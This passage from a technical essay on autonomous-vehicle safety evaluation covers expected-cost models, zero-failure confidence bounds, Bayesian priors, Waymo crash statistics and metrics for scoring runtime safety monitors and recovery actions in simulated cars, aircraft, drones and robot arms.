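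One partial remedy is to give different collisions different costs. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) classifies accidents above 15 m/s (54 km/h) as serious and those below that speed as minor. In its worst case for failures of the driving policy alone, a car has a serious accident within 9,100 hours with probability 0.012 and a minor one with probability just over 0.02. If a serious accident costs 100 times as much as a minor one, serious accidents make up about 98% of the combined expected cost, although they are rarer.

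Many people object to trading lives against delays at all, not just to the exchange rate. If a death is valued only by the time lost, it counts the same as making a million commuters 21 minutes late. A single total also ignores who gains and who loses. Defenders can reply that society already makes such trades whenever it sets a speed limit above walking pace. This shows that the trade is hard to avoid, but not that any particular exchange rate is right.

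Analysts don't always have to set one. Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions, such as lives and property, and suggest asking the decision-maker whether a lower risk is worth its extra cost. Publishing a break-even value, like the 144 seconds for A and B, similarly leaves the judgment to the decision-maker. This resolves disagreement only when the break-even value is far from any value people would defend.

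### Rates that are hard to measure

The model needs values of $f$, $c$ and $a$ for real roads, and the most important of them may be the hardest to measure. Popov and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be in a 2022 study that took the frequency of hazards from drone recordings of German highways. They counted a hazard whenever the car would have less than five seconds to a collision if the vehicle ahead braked or the one behind sped up. Hazards began after an average of about 18 seconds of normal driving.

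At that rate, a car encounters over a million hazards in a year of nonstop driving (9,100 hours). If it had a one-in-a-million chance of an accident in each hazard it perceived correctly, the probability of an accident over that year exceeded 80%. If it handled every correctly perceived hazard safely but overlooked one hazard in 10,000, the probability was almost 2%. The estimate therefore depends on whether a failure probability is zero or one in a million, and no ordinary test can distinguish the two.

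Popov and colleagues accept in the 2025 study that how to estimate the parameters reliably remains an open question. They add that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate directly, a prediction based on parameters estimated from the same data would be less certain than the direct count.

They think such models are valuable earlier, when engineers have to decide which component to improve. Sensitivity analysis helps because it can show that some parameters don't matter. In the 2022 study, making the delay in noticing an overlooked hazard ten times longer had no visible effect on safety, so engineers don't need to measure that delay precisely. In the intersection model, perception errors were most harmful during fast driving between intersections, so developers can start there. Rough values are enough to reach these conclusions, which hold only within the ranges the researchers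 tried.

Hazards that nobody has listed are a further problem. Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a category for them and estimating its probability from the fact that none has occurred so far. This is better than assuming a probability of zero, but it doesn't help estimate the cost of such events, which could be much worse than the foreseen ones.

### Equal averages, unequal disasters

Like other averages, expected cost can hide rare, severe harm. Suppose one car loses 10,000 seconds to a collision once in every thousand crossings, and another loses 10 million seconds to a collision once in every million. Both have an expected cost of 10 seconds per crossing.

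Publishing the risk curve along with its mean answers this objection. The first car has a one-in-1,000 chance per crossing of losing at least 10,000 seconds, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance, but only the second can lose 10 million seconds. A regulator who wants to avoid catastrophes can see this from the curve and set a limit on it. However, the regulator then no longer has the convenience of a single figure and is back to choosing a limit.

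### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying $f$ by $1 - c$ is safe only if $c$ describes the moments when hazards occur. Fog, for example, makes the controller's mistakes more likely and also blinds the monitor:

| Weather | Share of crossings | $f$ | $c$ | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25% |
| Fog | 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 30.25% |

Averaged over all crossings, $f$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.9, which would give a collision in 1% of crossings. The true figure is 3.25%, because most hazards occur in fog, where the monitor performs worst. The formula gives the right answer if testers average $c$ over hazards instead of crossings, which gives $c$ = 0.675. With the earlier values for $a$, $d$ and $K$, the expected loss is then about 328 seconds instead of 103.

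State models can include shared causes. Drago and colleagues let a single event disable several complex components, and their baseline treats 12.5% of each component's failure rate as shared. Changing that share hardly affected the balance between safe and unsafe endings, and it didn't change the ranking of designs by mean time to failure. More shared failures lengthened the mean time to failure, because three components that fail together produce one event instead of three. These results are mildly reassuring about the comparison of designs. But the shared events occur at a constant rate regardless of road conditions, so the model cannot represent fog, which arrives at the same time as the hazards.

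## The case for a bound on the probability of failure

An expected cost is only as reliable as the rates used to calculate it, and those rates may rest on very little evidence. Controller B had no collisions in 15 runs, so its observed collision rate is zero, but that doesn't show it can't collide. Safety assessors, the engineers who judge whether a system is fit to operate, therefore want a claim with a stated confidence, for instance that the probability of a collision is below 1% per run. On this view, an observed rate measures dependability only when it supports such a claim.

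Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that anyone who quantifies risk should also have to demonstrate that the software meets its numerical limit. They concluded that nobody could do this for the most critical software until it had been in use for a very long time.

### The zero-failure bound

If a car collides with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that it completes $n$ runs without a collision is

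$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 1%, a car completes 299 clean runs only 4.95% of the time, and with a higher $p$ even less often. Testers who see 299 clean runs can therefore claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%. For a confidence level $C$, they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which at 95% is roughly $3/p$.

| Claim about the collision probability per run | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
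|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

B's 15 clean runs support only the claim that it collides in fewer than 18.1% of runs.

The 95% means that if testers apply the 299-run rule to cars that collide in 1% of runs or more, they will wrongly pass at most 5% of them. A car that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of having a collision rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how good the car was likely to be before the test.

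The rule also rejects many good cars. A car with a collision probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one collision in 299 runs. Testers can allow for one collision by planning 473 runs instead, but they have to decide this in advance. If they extend the test only after seeing a collision, they increase the chance that a bad car passes.

### What the bound assumes

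The runs have to be independent. If testers replay the same simulation 299 times with the same traffic and the same random numbers, they have in effect done one run. They also can't count each decision within a run as a separate trial, since hundreds in a row may concern the same cyclist.

The system also has to stay the same throughout the test, and the scenarios have to occur as often as they do in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure for software applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody at the time knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

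Even a representative sample can miss a serious fault. Suppose 1% of crossings involve a pedestrian and a car hits every pedestrian it meets. The car has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, because that is the chance that none of the runs includes a pedestrian. A car that hits half the pedestrians it meets has a collision probability of 0.5%, so it actually meets the 1% limit. Testers who want to protect pedestrians need a separate bound for pedestrian crossings.

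### Very rare failures

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied the same formula to aircraft. If software processes $K$ inputs per second and fails on each with probability $p$, the probability that it fails within $t$ seconds is

$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}.$$

Suppose the probability that the software fails during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At ten inputs per second, $p$ must then be about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ or less. The mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that a single failure would give a very poor estimate, and that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

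A requirement this strict is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Cheap computing has made longer tests possible. At 30 seconds each, the 2,995 runs needed for a 0.1% claim take only 25 hours of simulated driving. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, agree that simulation has helped, but point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that identifies failures can be trusted. If simulated drivers brake for the car more readily than real ones, more runs will only make the testers more confident in a wrong estimate.

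### From runs to road miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the argument to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial. Its benchmarks are the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
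| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures for estimating a rate are much higher because the testers need to observe about 96 failures. The figures for the last goal are set to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

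Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400 years "just silly". He calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would need only 14 years. The calculation is correct, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released them, and Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could prove safety before release.

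A fleet can demonstrate a bound on frequent events in far fewer miles. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) uses a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who had one crash every 15,414 miles. It doubles this distance, on the assumption that one of the two parties usually causes a crash, and concludes that a driverless fleet has to cover 92,355 miles without causing a crash to show with 95% confidence that it causes crashes no more often than the human drivers. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the distance is about 510,000 miles.

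They then examined 21 crashes that the robotaxi company Waymo had reported from 1.24 million driverless miles in the city up to February 2024, and judged that Waymo's cars had caused five of them. Readers may distrust this judgement because many reports lacked detail, but even if all 21 are counted, the rate is only one crash every 59,000 miles.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo has since driven far enough to support claims about serious injuries. Waymo puts its total at over 270 million driverless miles in five American cities by the end of June 2026, and Waymo's figures for the individual cities add up to 271.3 million. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the differences, from which one can work out the approximate counts:

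| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |

These intervals are calculated from the approximate counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of about 21. This is a strong result even if the benchmark is off by a factor of two.

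Waymo's mileage is not directly comparable with the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table. That figure requires a record without a single death, and the published category combines deaths with serious injuries. The figure also uses the death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) warn in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* that comparisons are likely to be biased unless both sides drive under the same conditions.

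An independent study is less favourable, though still positive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, one of the four cities. The study covers an earlier period and a different type of crash than Waymo's figures, so it doesn't contradict them.

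### Adding prior evidence

Engineers have usually reviewed a car's design and run earlier versions in simulation before its final test begins. The zero-failure bound ignores this evidence, but Bayesian inference includes it through the prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$. The assessor multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed test results given that value, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

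Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge should believe. After a time $t_0$ without a failure, the probability of getting through a further time $t$ without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 299 clean runs, the car has about a 50% chance of completing another 299 without a collision and a 9% chance of completing another 2,990. An assessor must observe a billion hours without a failure before the chance of another billion failure-free hours reaches 50%.

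Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible value of $p$. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that $p$ is at most 0.1%", and then assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $L$ be the higher limit that the test is meant to support. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $L$, where a bad car is hardest to detect. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that $p$ is no higher than $L$ is at least

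$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-L)^n}.$$

With $\theta$ = 90%, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% and $L$ = 1%, the probability that this particular car meets the limit reaches 95% after 83 clean runs. The confidence level of the zero-failure bound does not give this probability.

### Individual cars and the fleet average

A single $p$ for a whole fleet can be misleading, because some cars drive in harder conditions than others. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) estimates a separate accident probability per mile for each driving condition, such as heavy traffic or snow. It estimates these probabilities from data pooled across the fleet, and uses each car's own record to estimate how much of its driving is in each condition.

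In one of Popov's invented examples, five cars begin with the same estimates for five conditions, and each drives 100 miles without an accident. His parameters imply an initial average accident probability of 0.23% per mile. If each car uses only its own data, the estimate for the first car falls to 0.21%, as expected after 100 accident-free miles, but the estimate for the third rises to 0.30%.

The third car drove 45 of its miles in the most dangerous condition, although the starting estimates put only a tenth of its driving there. Those clean miles show that the car is often in that condition, but they are too few to show that the condition is much safer than assumed. With the pooled data, the car's estimate is 0.26%, still worse than at the start. A manufacturer who looked only at the fleet average would not notice that this car might exceed its safety limit.

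Popov could not find an accident database detailed enough to test the method on real driving. The method also assumes that a car can reliably recognise the condition it is in, and that learning about one condition doesn't change the estimates for the others. The second assumption is doubtful, since a single perception fault could cause accidents both at night and in rain. Popov shows that if the accident probabilities are strongly correlated across conditions, high overall risks become more likely.

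### Delay, gridlock and failed recovery

Testers can set bounds on other kinds of failure as well as collisions. A bound on collisions alone doesn't cover delay or discomfort, and a parked car would meet it. Littlewood and Strigini list availability and the probability of failure on demand among the measures that suit different systems.

For the intersection, testers could count gridlock as a separate failure. If a car completes 299 runs with neither a collision nor a gridlock, both probabilities are below 1% with 95% confidence, so testers need no extra runs. They can treat delay the same way by choosing a cut-off. If 59 crossings in a row take less than 30 seconds, they can claim with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of crossings take longer. Comfort violations are too common for a zero-failure test, so testers would have to use a bound that allows some failures.

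Only runs that contain a danger count towards estimating how often recovery fails. To claim that fewer than 1% of recoveries fail, testers have to see 299 successful recoveries and no failures. If one ordinary run in ten contains a danger, that takes about 2,990 runs, so it's quicker to stage the dangers. If all 299 staged dangers end well and real dangers occur in at most 10% of ordinary crossings, the collision probability is below 0.1% per crossing. Showing this with ordinary runs alone would take 2,995 of them without a collision. The shortcut works only if the staged dangers resemble the real ones, including in conditions such as fog, and include dangers that the monitor misses.

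To decide how much delay a lower collision limit is worth, a buyer still needs something like expected cost.

### Software updates

Strictly speaking, the count of clean runs restarts with each update, because the earlier runs were made with the old version. Even a repair can make a system worse, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be sure it hasn't except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. For the same reason, Waymo's 271 million miles are weaker evidence about the software its cars run today than about how the service as a whole has performed.

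Some engineers try to use the old evidence by fitting a trend to the times between failures as they repair faults. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a command-and-control system had an estimated mean time to the next failure of 289 units of running time after 40 failures. After 130 failures and almost 12 times as much testing, the estimate was 1,054, only 3.6 times as long. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain can cause failures extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

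Large fleets make the problem easier, at least for common events. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, Waymo can test a new software version against the human injury rate within weeks. To support Kalra and Paddock's claim about deaths, however, it would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months and have no deaths in that time. Few companies would, or should, delay safety improvements that long for the sake of a statistical test.

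An assessor can also treat the old version's record as prior evidence about the new one and lower the starting confidence to allow for new faults. This is better than ignoring the old miles or counting them in full. The assessor has to judge how much to lower it, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues listed how to measure safety under continual updates among the questions that still needed clarity.

### When the prior decides the result

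In the calculation above, an assessor who starts out 50% confident needs 326 clean runs to reach 95%. One who starts at 90% needs 83, and one who starts at 95% needs none. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the testing required by being more optimistic at the start.

The effect is worse for rarer failures. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must in effect believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins. A good track record does not easily justify such a belief. If a company's method has met its target in all ten earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success in the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%.

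Strigini defends the approach in an exchange that Jones quotes. He considers it more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to what engineers could already claim than to assume they knew nothing beforehand, because nobody develops a car without taking many precautions. He accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence before it.

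Assessors can limit the problem by publishing the result for several priors, so that readers can see how much of the confidence comes from the test. Regulators can also cap the reliability that anyone may claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needs greater safety must get it from separate protection systems.

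Some engineers would rather require good development practice than use probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice doesn't guarantee a very reliable system, and that the evidence for how well the recommended practices work is thin. They think a calculation that shows little basis for confidence in a system is useful. That seems right, since the alternative is to approve the system without knowing how little basis there is.

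## Deciding whether a recovery succeeded

Testers can set a bound on failed recoveries only if they can tell which recoveries succeeded. They can't work this out from the share of flagged runs without a collision, because that share includes runs where the intervention was unnecessary. For the same reason, it couldn't replace the missing recovery success rate in the ninety-run study.

Suppose controllers A and B each have a monitor and an emergency brake that fires at most once per run. The monitor flags five of A's 15 runs, and two of those five still end in a collision. It flags six of B's runs, and none of those six end in a collision. The success rate per activation is 60% for A and 100% for B.

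### Replaying the runs with the monitor off

To find out what the brake achieved, testers can repeat each run with the monitor switched off, using the same scenario and the same random seed (the number from which a simulator generates its random events). Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a driving simulation in which researchers did this to count both the failures a monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Each flagged run then has one of four results:

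| Monitor off | Monitor on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | No collision | Averted |
| Collision | Collision | Unresolved |
| No collision | No collision | Needless intervention |
| No collision | Collision | Induced |

If the simulation is deterministic, an unflagged run has the same outcome with or without recovery. If an unflagged run ends in a collision, the monitor missed a danger, so the run also counts as unresolved.

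With the monitor off, A collides in four runs and B in one. If the brake caused no new collisions, the results are:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs without a collision | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Harm prevented per real hazard | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Harm left over | 2 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |
| Needless interventions | 1 of 5 flagged runs | 5 of 6 flagged runs |

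A's monitor prevented two collisions and B's prevented only one, although B's has a 100% success rate per real hazard. That rate comes from a single hazard, which is far too little evidence to judge a brake by. B has fewer collisions than A mainly because it drives more safely to begin with.

Measuring lost service requires comparing clearance times. Suppose B would have crossed in 18 seconds instead of 24 in each of the five runs with a needless stop. Those stops then delayed B by 30 seconds in total, or an average of two seconds per run over all 15. Thirty seconds is a small delay to accept for preventing a collision, even though five of the six stops were needless. The trade-off would be worse in ordinary traffic, where hazards are much rarer. The monitor may also have caused some of B's three gridlocks, but only if it raised a flag in those runs. Otherwise B would have got stuck without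 it too.

### Induced collisions

A's totals of four collisions without the monitor and two with it could also mean that the brake averted three of the four collisions and caused a new one in the fifth flagged run, for example because a van hit the stopping car from behind. Testers have to compare the runs one by one to tell the two cases apart.

Aviation engineers face the same problem with systems that warn pilots of other aircraft. They use the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and puts the chance that such an event is an actual collision below 10%. The review reports that the risk ratio is internationally accepted as a safety metric.

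*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) splits the risk ratio into an unresolved part and an induced part. With collisions in place of near-collisions, A's risk ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. All of it is unresolved under the first explanation, and half of it is induced under the second. An engineer would respond to the first case by looking for a stronger or earlier brake, which could make the second case worse. Some induced events are normal because an evasive manoeuvre changes the encounter, but a large number is a sign that the system creates a hazard under particular conditions.

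The risk ratio doesn't count unnecessary interventions, so *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) reports it alongside the alert rate. Unnecessary alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system, and pilots don't benefit from warnings they ignore.

### Where replay fails

Replay can classify a run only if the two versions start out identical except for the monitor. In heavy traffic, small differences can grow quickly. After a seven-second delay, a car meets different vehicles at the far side of the intersection. It may hit one of them, or miss one it would otherwise have hit, and either outcome is largely luck. If the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, an extra event can also change every later draw. Giving each vehicle its own sequence helps. Testers can also limit the comparison to the first few seconds after the flag, but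 then they miss any gridlock that follows.

A nondeterministic controller, such as a language model that samples its answers, may drive differently each time even if nothing else changes. There is then no definite answer to whether the brake was needless in a single run. Testers have to repeat the run many times from the moment of the flag, both with the monitor on and with it off. If the car collides in 12 of 16 repetitions with the monitor off and in 4 of 16 with it on, the brake has lowered the estimated chance of a collision from 75% to 25%.

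Even when individual runs with and without the monitor don't match, the difference in collision rates over many runs is a fair estimate of the monitor's net effect. Testers lose only the breakdown into averted collisions, needless interventions and induced collisions.

Replay can also fail because of mistakes in the test equipment. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated robot runs from saved states. All 3,000 of their seeded test replays reproduced the recorded movements exactly, but a stricter test showed that the robot's observations did not match in scenarios with sensor noise. They fixed the problem and repeated the affected runs. Anyone replaying a ghost-obstacle attack would need a similar check that the ghost appears in the same place.

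Testers can't repeat exactly the same event on a real road, such as a pedestrian stepping out. They can rebuild the situation in a simulator, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulations often differ significantly from reality. They add that the true state of the surroundings is often unknown while the system is running, so people have to label recordings afterwards. In principle, testers could compare cars with and without the monitor, but they would have to let the cars without it crash.

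### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting collisions treats all of them alike. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give more general definitions, which they developed for monitors that look for perception errors. Each case $i$ has a safety return $R^S_i$, which is lower the more harm follows, and a mission return $R^M_i$, which is higher the more of its task the system completes. Over $n$ cases,

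$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(R^S_{i,\text{on}} - R^S_{i,\text{off}}\right),$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(R^S_{i,\text{ideal}} - R^S_{i,\text{on}}\right),$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(R^M_{i,\text{off}} - R^M_{i,\text{on}}\right).$$

"On" and "off" refer to the monitor, and "ideal" refers to the same system with perfect perception, which is assumed always to act safely. If each collision lowers the safety return by 1, A's monitor has a safety gain of 2/15 = 0.133 and a residual hazard of 0.133. B's monitor has a safety gain of 0.067 and a residual hazard of 0.

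An induced collision lowers the safety gain and raises the residual hazard, so A's totals are the same under either explanation. Testers should therefore report induced collisions separately.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, so their sum must be the same for every monitor tested on the same cases. This makes published results easy to check.

### Detection errors and accidents

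The choice of returns can completely change how a monitor is judged, as Guerin and colleagues showed in the driving simulator CARLA. In their scenario, a car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An object detector looks for pedestrians in the camera image, and the car brakes if the detector finds one in the car's path. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, rain and sun glare.

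They scored the same monitor in two ways:

| What counts as harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of detection errors and raised false alarms in only 6.5% of frames. However, it prevented half of the accidents (four of eight, judging from these figures) and reduced the system's availability by 80%.

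Availability falls so much more because a single false alarm can stop the car for the rest of the run. If a monitor raised false alarms in 1% of frames, independently of each other, it would stop the car in 89% of 220-frame runs.

The 80% figure depends on Guerin and colleagues' assumption that emergency braking ends the run. A car that could drive on after a few seconds would lose far less. They also assume that the car stops instantly, which probably overstates the safety gain, since a real car needs distance to stop. The experiment therefore shows that the scoring matters, but it is a poor guide to how much performance a car would lose with such a monitor on the road.

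### A landing monitor, scored by image

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the same three metrics to a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The program made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. They tested three monitors, separately and in combination. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended approach, the second whether the image's brightness and similar properties resemble those of the training images, and the third whether the program's internal values resemble those from its correct detections.

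The table's last column, which is not from the study, gives the safety gain of a monitor that rejects the same share of images at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
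| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together the monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they also reject 31.1% of all images needlessly, and rejecting the same number of images at random would catch nearly as many errors. Only the monitor of internal values does much better than chance on this test. The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the position monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the intended approach even when the program can handle them.

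Dario and colleagues also tested the monitors on images with added blur, fog, noise and other disturbances. Under the heaviest noise, the image monitor caught every error, for a residual hazard of zero. But it was useless, because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% that the program had read correctly.

These figures are per image, not per landing. If an aircraft abandoned its approach after one rejected image, it would rarely land. If it waited for ten rejections in a row, false alarms might rarely end an approach, but the aircraft could react too late to a real error. Dario and colleagues did not simulate either rule, but they conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical systems.

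Most errors are also harmless. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) scored several monitors of a car's object detector on all missed objects and then only on missed cars directly ahead. When only these hazardous errors counted, the monitor they propose had an availability cost of 0.03, far lower than the others, but its safety gain was zero. They argue that little was left to gain because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. But the monitor caught no hazardous errors, so this test showed no benefit from it, even though it rarely interfered.

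The results also fail the check on sums. For hazardous errors, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Small differences between these monitors are therefore not reliable.

### When the recovery makes things worse

Rejecting a correct output usually only causes a delay, but it can be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that can no longer determine their position and must land in a city. The drone's main program picks candidate landing zones, and the monitor rejects those that seem to contain a road or building. If no candidate remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

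The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by its decisions on individual candidate zones, but about a third when judged by where the drone ended up (a safety gain of 0.108, with a residual hazard of 0.212). If the monitor rejects a good zone, the drone may have no better option than the parachute, and in some cases the monitor's safety gain was negative.

Emergency braking has the same weakness. Ferreira and colleagues point out that it may be unsafe on a highway, and that handing control to a human driver is dangerous when there is little time to react. A test with no traffic behind the car cannot show whether braking would cause a rear-end collision, so testers should include following vehicles that can react to the braking.

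### Partial recovery

A recovery can fail to prevent a collision and still do a lot of good. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps out seven metres ahead, and it brakes immediately at 6 m/s². It needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at

$$v = \sqrt{10^2 - 2 \cdot 6 \cdot 7} = 4 \text{ m/s}.$$

If a car loses 84% of its kinetic energy before hitting a pedestrian, the recovery success rate counts this as a failure, the same as a collision at full speed. But the pedestrian is much more likely to survive the slower collision.

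Safety gain can account for a less severe collision if the safety return depends on severity. If the return is proportional to the collision's energy and a collision at 10 m/s has a return of −1, the slower collision, at 4 m/s, has a return of −0.16. The safety gain for this run is then 0.84 and the residual hazard 0.16. Energy is only a rough stand-in for injury, so testers may prefer an estimate of injury risk, but either is better than treating the two collisions as equal.

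Service can recover partially. A car that avoids a collision but stays stuck in the intersection has recovered its safety but not its ability to cross. Testers can show this by reporting one of three outcomes for each run with a real hazard: collided, stayed safe but got stuck, or crossed safely.

### Time to recover

The time to recover also depends on the aim. If the car in the earlier example brakes from 10 m/s to a standstill, waits three seconds and accelerates again, it stops moving towards the pedestrian after 1.7 seconds and regains its old speed after 11.3 seconds. A developer working on the brake would want the first figure, and a passenger would notice the second.

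Testers also have to decide when to start measuring recovery time. If they start when the monitor flags a danger, a monitor that detects every danger two seconds late has the same recovery times as one that detects it immediately. Starting when the danger arises is better, but testers can establish that moment only with a simulator or a careful review of recordings.

As with clearance times, the share of cars that recover within a fixed time is a better measure than the average recovery time of the cars that recovered. The car should also stay safe afterwards, as Chen and colleagues' resilience formula requires.

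### Whether recovery was still possible

Replay with the monitor off shows whether a danger was real, but not whether a different or earlier intervention would have averted it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues investigated this with simulated robot arms that follow plain-language instructions, such as moving an object to a given place. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every eight or ten steps, then restarted from each saved state several times.

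In some restarts the robot continued immediately, while in others it first followed a fixed script in which it froze, released any object it was holding and pulled its arm back. A saved state counted as recoverable if the chance of succeeding within the remainder of the 220-step time limit was cautiously estimated at 50% or more.

One of the two controllers failed in 66 runs of the main test. Of these, 14 had a recoverable point if the robot continued, 33 if it used the script, and 34 if it could do either. The other 32 had no such point, so even a perfectly timed alarm would have been unlikely to help when these were the only two responses available. Counting all 66 as opportunities for recovery would penalize the monitor for failures that need a better script or controller.

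A deterministic robot that continues from a saved state should fail again. The 14 successes occurred because the restarts included small random disturbances to the arm's movements, which sometimes helped. When the researchers removed the disturbances, continuing never succeeded in the 61 failures they could replay exactly, while the script still provided a recoverable point in 31 of them.

The script did not always help. For a deliberately weakened controller, it reduced the number of failures with a recoverable point from 50 to 43 out of 51, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 under stronger disturbances. A recovery action that helps one controller can therefore hinder another.

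The chance to recover often passed early. In the main test, the median last recoverable point was step 44 if the robot continued and step 64 if it used the script. When the robot dropped an object, the last point from which continuing was likely to work was typically 34 steps earlier. Most alarms came too late for continuing to work, but so did about 73% of alarms raised at random. When there is so little time to recover, late alarms alone are therefore weak evidence against a monitor.

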